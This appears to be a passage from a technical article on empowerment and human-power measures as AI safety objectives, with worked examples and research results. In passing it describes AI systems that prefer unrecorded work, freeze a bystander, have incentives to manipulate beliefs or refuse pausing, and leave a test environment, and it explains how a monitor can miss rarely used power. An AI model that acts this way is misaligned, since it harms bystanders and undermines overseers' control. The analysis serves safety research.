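A robot arm that can place a pin at any of 1,024 neighbouring points has 10 bits of control over something that hardly matters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an agent that can press, or leave alone, a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes. The agent's empowerment is only 1 bit, the same as for a lamp switch. In another of the paper's examples, someone writes down the agent's every action, which gives the agent the maximum possible empowerment even if its actions change nothing else.

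Both results come from outcome entropy, which depends on how probable the outcomes are, not on how much they differ from one another. The homes all go dark together, so the button leads to only two outcomes and outcome entropy can't exceed 1 bit. A million separate switches would provide a million bits.

The note-taker gives different results to actions that would otherwise have the same one. With the panel of 100 dead buttons, outcome entropy rises from zero to log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits if someone writes down which button the agent presses. Residual entropy stays at zero because the action determines the note's contents. A note-taker who wrote down random numbers would raise both entropies equally and add no empowerment.

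Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an AI system's empowerment, which might keep it out of positions where it could do damage. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot keep its bucket of water away from delicate electronics, even if it has no plan to pour any out. They concluded that the simple version of the penalty wouldn't work, because empowerment measures "precision of control over the environment more than total impact".

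Penalizing empowerment reverses the sign of both terms, so the agent scores higher with fewer distinguishable outcomes and with noise that hides its actions. It would choose the button, with a penalty of 1 bit, over a panel of ten working lamp switches, with a penalty of 10. It would also choose to work where nobody records what it does, which is a bad incentive for a system that people want to supervise. It could make the floor slippery, since slips reduce the empowerment of a robot with four moves from 2 bits to 0.96. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

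Later work looked at narrower penalties. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions minimizing only the irreversible or "destructive" component of empowerment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers penalizing a drop in empowerment relative to a baseline but concludes that this would miss some side effects. For example, an agent that breaks a vase and picks up a key might have no less empowerment than before.

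### Attaining goals and revealing them

Empowerment can't tell the button from the lamp switch because nothing in its formula refers to what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that does. A goal is a set of states in which some condition holds, such as "the kitchen is clean". The capability C(g) is the probability that a person would reach goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power combines the capabilities for a whole list of possible goals:

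individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of individual power, whatever the value of ζ. The table applies the formula to the lottery, the two doors and the three targets, treating each outcome as one goal and leaving out the discount. All figures are in bits.

| Options | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
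|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Two doors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three targets | 0.825 | 1.35 | 1.12 |

Individual power ranks the targets first and the lottery last, as the average best reward did with uniform rewards.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, which they call goal revelation. A person pursues one of N possible goals, and an observer watches the resulting sequence of states without knowing which goal it is. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and that sequence, or the number of bits the observer learns about the goal. It has the same form as the mutual information in skill learning, with the person's goal in place of the code z.

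They prove that the quantities form a chain:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here is their version for whole sequences of states. The proof takes the three inequalities in turn:

1. The observer guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal the sequence satisfies. If people attain their goals 90% of the time, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the success rate into a minimum number of bits. With two equally likely goals, the minimum is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.
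2. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the states can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. A theorem by James Massey extends this to people who react to what they see.
3. Empowerment is the maximum over every way of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways.

The first step assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no sequence satisfies two of them. A robot that increases a person's individual power, their ability to attain goals, also raises the guaranteed minimum for the other quantities, but raising those quantities doesn't necessarily increase individual power.

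### A toggle board and a scrambled interface

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that empowerment can be high when no goal is attainable. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to enter one particular room. A nearby board has seven on-off toggles unrelated to any goal. At each of three steps, the person can head for a room, flip a toggle or wait. A robot decides whether the doors or the toggles will work.

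If only the toggles work, the person has eight distinguishable actions at each step: seven flips and doing nothing. Over three steps, this gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. The person can't enter any room, so individual power is the logarithm of zero, which is unbounded below, and goal revelation is zero. If only the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. These 13 sequences give log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits of empowerment. The person can attain every goal with certainty, and goal revelation reaches its maximum of 2 bits.

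A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore lock all the doors. This is still true if only the final state counts, as in the original definition, rather than the whole sequence. With the doors locked, the person can leave the board in 64 configurations (6 bits), while with the doors working they can end up in five places (2.32 bits). Nothing is random, so residual entropy is zero throughout and the problem comes entirely from the variety term. Adding toggles or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

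Goal revelation has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high even when a person never attains their goal. Suppose an interface has two buttons for two equally likely goals. Each button delivers its goal 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same error. The observer learns the goal unless there is an error, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, a person who presses the usual button gets the wrong result 90% of the time and an error the rest of the time. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out what the person wanted.

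Entropy does not depend on labels, so outcome entropy is 1.37 bits and residual entropy is 0.47 bits with either wiring. This does no harm in skill learning, where it doesn't matter which code leads to which outcome, but a person cares which button delivers which result. The example assumes that the person keeps pressing the usual button. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other one and succeed 90% of the time again, so the person in the example has lost knowledge of how to use their control.

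### How often the measures agree

These examples are deliberately extreme. To examine less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed all three quantities for the 50,000 random choices described earlier. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits. Goal revelation was 0.497 bits, or 85% of average empowerment, and individual power guaranteed 0.274 bits.

Each choice had five equally likely goals, or 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so an observer usually remained unsure about the goal. Noise accounted for 1.69 bits of the remaining uncertainty. Another 0.14 bits arose because, in a third of the choices, a person would take the same action for two different goals.

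| | Empowerment and goal revelation | Goal revelation and individual power | Empowerment and individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Same best choice out of 50 | 57.8% | 41.8% | not given |

The same choice had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of groups. Each group contained 50 choices, so two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the 57.8% to a coin flip, which understates the agreement. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the choice with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

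The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the number of options grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. The simulation also had no useless toggles or swapped wires, so neither of the failures above could occur in it. The results therefore support empowerment as a rough guide only where most of what a person can control matters to them.

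### One agent's choices are another agent's noise

Control also becomes harder to interpret when several agents share an environment. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and either switch toggles it. If nobody touches the upper switch, a person at the bottom has 1 bit of control over the lamp. If someone upstairs unpredictably flips the upper switch half the time, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the person downstairs does. The outcome entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it remains once the downstairs person's action is known, so that person has no control. If the upper switch is flipped only one time in ten, the person downstairs has 0.53 bits of control.

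The person upstairs may choose deliberately, but their choice counts as noise for the person downstairs, who doesn't know about it. Each person would have 1 bit of empowerment if the other did nothing. These add up to 2 bits, although together they control only one lamp with two states.

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. A robot that can vary its position by about 1 metre, with 10 centimetres of noise, has 3.33 bits of control. If an equally strong robot pushes it around unpredictably, the noise variance becomes 101 times as large and control falls to 0.50 bits.

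*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses this idea to simulate agents that each maximize their own empowerment. Each agent treats the others' possible actions as noise, and an algorithm adjusts all the action distributions until no agent can increase its empowerment by changing its own. In one test, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent tried to control the angle of its own pendulum. When one agent was much stronger, it swung its pendulum upright and held it there while the tendon restrained the weaker agent's pendulum. Agents of similar strength could both get their pendulums upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When one agent maximized the other's empowerment, the other could swing its pendulum upright with less strength than it needed on its own.

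A larger simulation had 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to align with their neighbours. When none of them maximized empowerment, they all ended up moving in the same direction, and their average control over their own headings declined. When each one maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another version, 99 agents maximized the empowerment of a single leader. The 99 aligned with one another while the leader moved against them, which reduced their own freedom of direction and increased the leader's.

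The options one agent gives another may be useless. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which two players must both reach a star, and one can step on a key that opens a lock for the other. If the lock is on the way to the star, the second player gains a useful move and becomes more certain about where to go, but if it is elsewhere, the extra moves don't help. They therefore measure whether a player's action makes its teammates more decisive, and argue that certainty can be worth more than extra choices.

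### Helping one person at another's expense

A button that cuts power to a million homes gives its holder 1 bit of empowerment, but a household with ten working lamp switches loses 10 bits when the power fails. Measuring the empowerment other people lose captures some of the impact that the holder's own empowerment misses.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured this kind of loss in small simulated worlds. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each pursue their own goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than when the assistant acted at random.

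They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant and trained assistants in two ways. One maximized the user's empowerment over three steps, without knowing the user's goal. The other inferred the goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
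|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows. Some assistants that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because doing so wouldn't have helped the user. The random assistant served as the baseline, so failing to free the bystander counted as disempowerment.

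Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants inferring the user's goal froze the bystander because its movements were noise that got in the user's way. An empowerment maximizer should have a similar motive, since freezing a bystander that unpredictably blocks the user would lower the user's residual entropy. In the experiment, however, the assistant always calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander would move at random, which Yang and colleagues think removed much of the incentive to freeze it. The low rate of 27% may therefore result partly from this assumption, and an assistant that estimated empowerment more accurately might freeze the bystander more often.

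The percentages also don't show how much the bystanders lost. The formal definition counts any drop, however small, so a rate close to half is hard to interpret by itself.

The researchers also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant devoted to the user disempowered the bystander. The joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. This approach also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, and someone has to decide how much weight each person gets.

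### Choosing which variables count

The simplest way to deal with the toggle board is to leave it out of the outcome. If only the person's final location counts, the toggles add 0 bits and the open doors add 2.32 bits. Leaving out the notes likewise removes the empowerment that the note-taker creates. SEE does something similar in Crafter, where it counts only the inventory.

The choice of outcome can change how a group behaves. In the flock, each agent acted to maximise its control over its heading, and the flock split in two. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* contrasts this with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, in which each agent acted to keep many different views of its surroundings available. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. The two methods differ in other ways, but both objectives reward an agent for keeping many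 future options.

This remedy makes empowerment much less general, because someone has to know in advance which variables matter. An agent also has no direct reason to preserve control over anything left off the list. The remedy doesn't fix every failure, either. A million homes that lose power together still count as only two outcomes, and scrambling an interface still leaves the entropies unchanged, whichever variables we keep.

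### Supplying a family of goals

A list of possible goals solves more of these problems. With the toggle board, individual power is 2 bits when the doors work and falls without limit when they don't. With the two-button interface, it is 0.85 bits at ζ = 1 for the correct wiring and again falls without limit after the swap. Notes about an agent's actions don't count unless someone's goal involves them.

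Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a set of requirements. One is that two certain outcomes should give a person more power than two coin tosses, which makes ζ greater than 1. They prefer ζ = 2. They also prove that if every final outcome is a goal and the person always picks the best action for it, individual power is at least the maximum over action distributions of

I(A;S′) − (ζ − 1)H(S′|A).

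This equals H(S′) − ζH(S′|A), so ζ plays the same role as the earlier weight λ. The lower bound is empowerment at ζ = 1, and at ζ = 2 it subtracts H(S′|A) a second time, which penalizes noise.

The right exponent still depends on what people want. The three targets rank above the two doors when the hit rate is above 67% at ζ = 1, or above 82% at ζ = 2. With uniform rewards, the targets are actually better when the hit rate is above 78%.

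For several people, Heitzig and Potham don't simply add up individual power. They use

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power),

where the sum runs over people and ξ controls how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each score 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the score is −0.09, although the total is the same. An assistant that maximized this score would have less reason to help a powerful user at the expense of a weak bystander than one that maximized the sum.

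The remedy requires a list of goals and a model of how people would act if they had each one. If the model predicts that people will keep pressing their usual button after the wires are swapped, the robot will calculate that the swap leaves them powerless, but if the model assumes that they always find the best button, the robot will calculate no loss. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot could increase its score by influencing which goals are on the list.

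Even with a suitable list, the objective can create unwanted incentives. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the approach, lists incentives to manipulate people's beliefs, to sometimes refuse to be paused, and to shift power from some people to others.

### Measuring empowerment without maximizing it

A third option is to use empowerment only as a measurement. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method for agents that act through text, for example by browsing websites. It converts each observation and action into a list of numbers. One network then scores how well a later observation fits the current one, and another scores how well it fits the current observation and action together. The average difference between the scores estimates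 effective empowerment.

In two simple text games, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with direct calculations. The researchers then tested four language models, including GPT-4o and o3, on copies of real websites. In three of the four types of site, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more task reward, with correlations of at least 0.83. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, possibly because reasoning about prices was harder than navigating. Across all sites and models, the correlation was only 0.39, but for simpler measures of variety it was 0.16 or less.

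On the copy of Reddit, one model left the test environment in 41% of its attempts, mostly for the real Reddit. Like the person at the toggle board, it had plenty of control over which pages it saw, but that control didn't help with its task. In a set of customer-service tasks, small models invented many kinds of invalid commands. These produced varied error messages that recorded the agent's actions, like the note-taker's notes. The smaller models therefore scored higher on empowerment than a larger one, even though all of them failed nearly every task.

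The most promising result involved access rights. Song and colleagues required agents to find a username and password before they could use a shop's administration site. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment score of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, where the negative figure reflects estimation error. Nothing in the method specified that logging in was important, so the researchers suggest that a similar monitor could flag when an AI system gains more access than its operators intended.

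Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a goal-based monitor that needs two averages from interaction records: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the possible goals each interaction attains, intended or not. Suppose there are four possible goals, and each interaction attains one on average. People would then attain their intended goal 25% of the time by chance. If they actually attain it 90% of the time, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates gives a lower bound of 1.37 bits on goal revelation.

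An interface that always delivered the wrong goal would also have a positive lower bound (0.42 bits), so whoever reads the monitor also needs to know which goal each person was pursuing and check whether people succeed more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this number, because using a measurement as a reward corrupts the measurement.

Monitoring empowerment avoids the incentives that come with maximizing or penalizing it, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself, and it can miss power that an agent rarely uses. Suppose an AI system controls the button for the million homes and presses it one time in a thousand. Its effective empowerment over the power supply is 0.011 bits, which could easily go unnoticed. The press would score 9.97 bits, but by then the homes would be without power.
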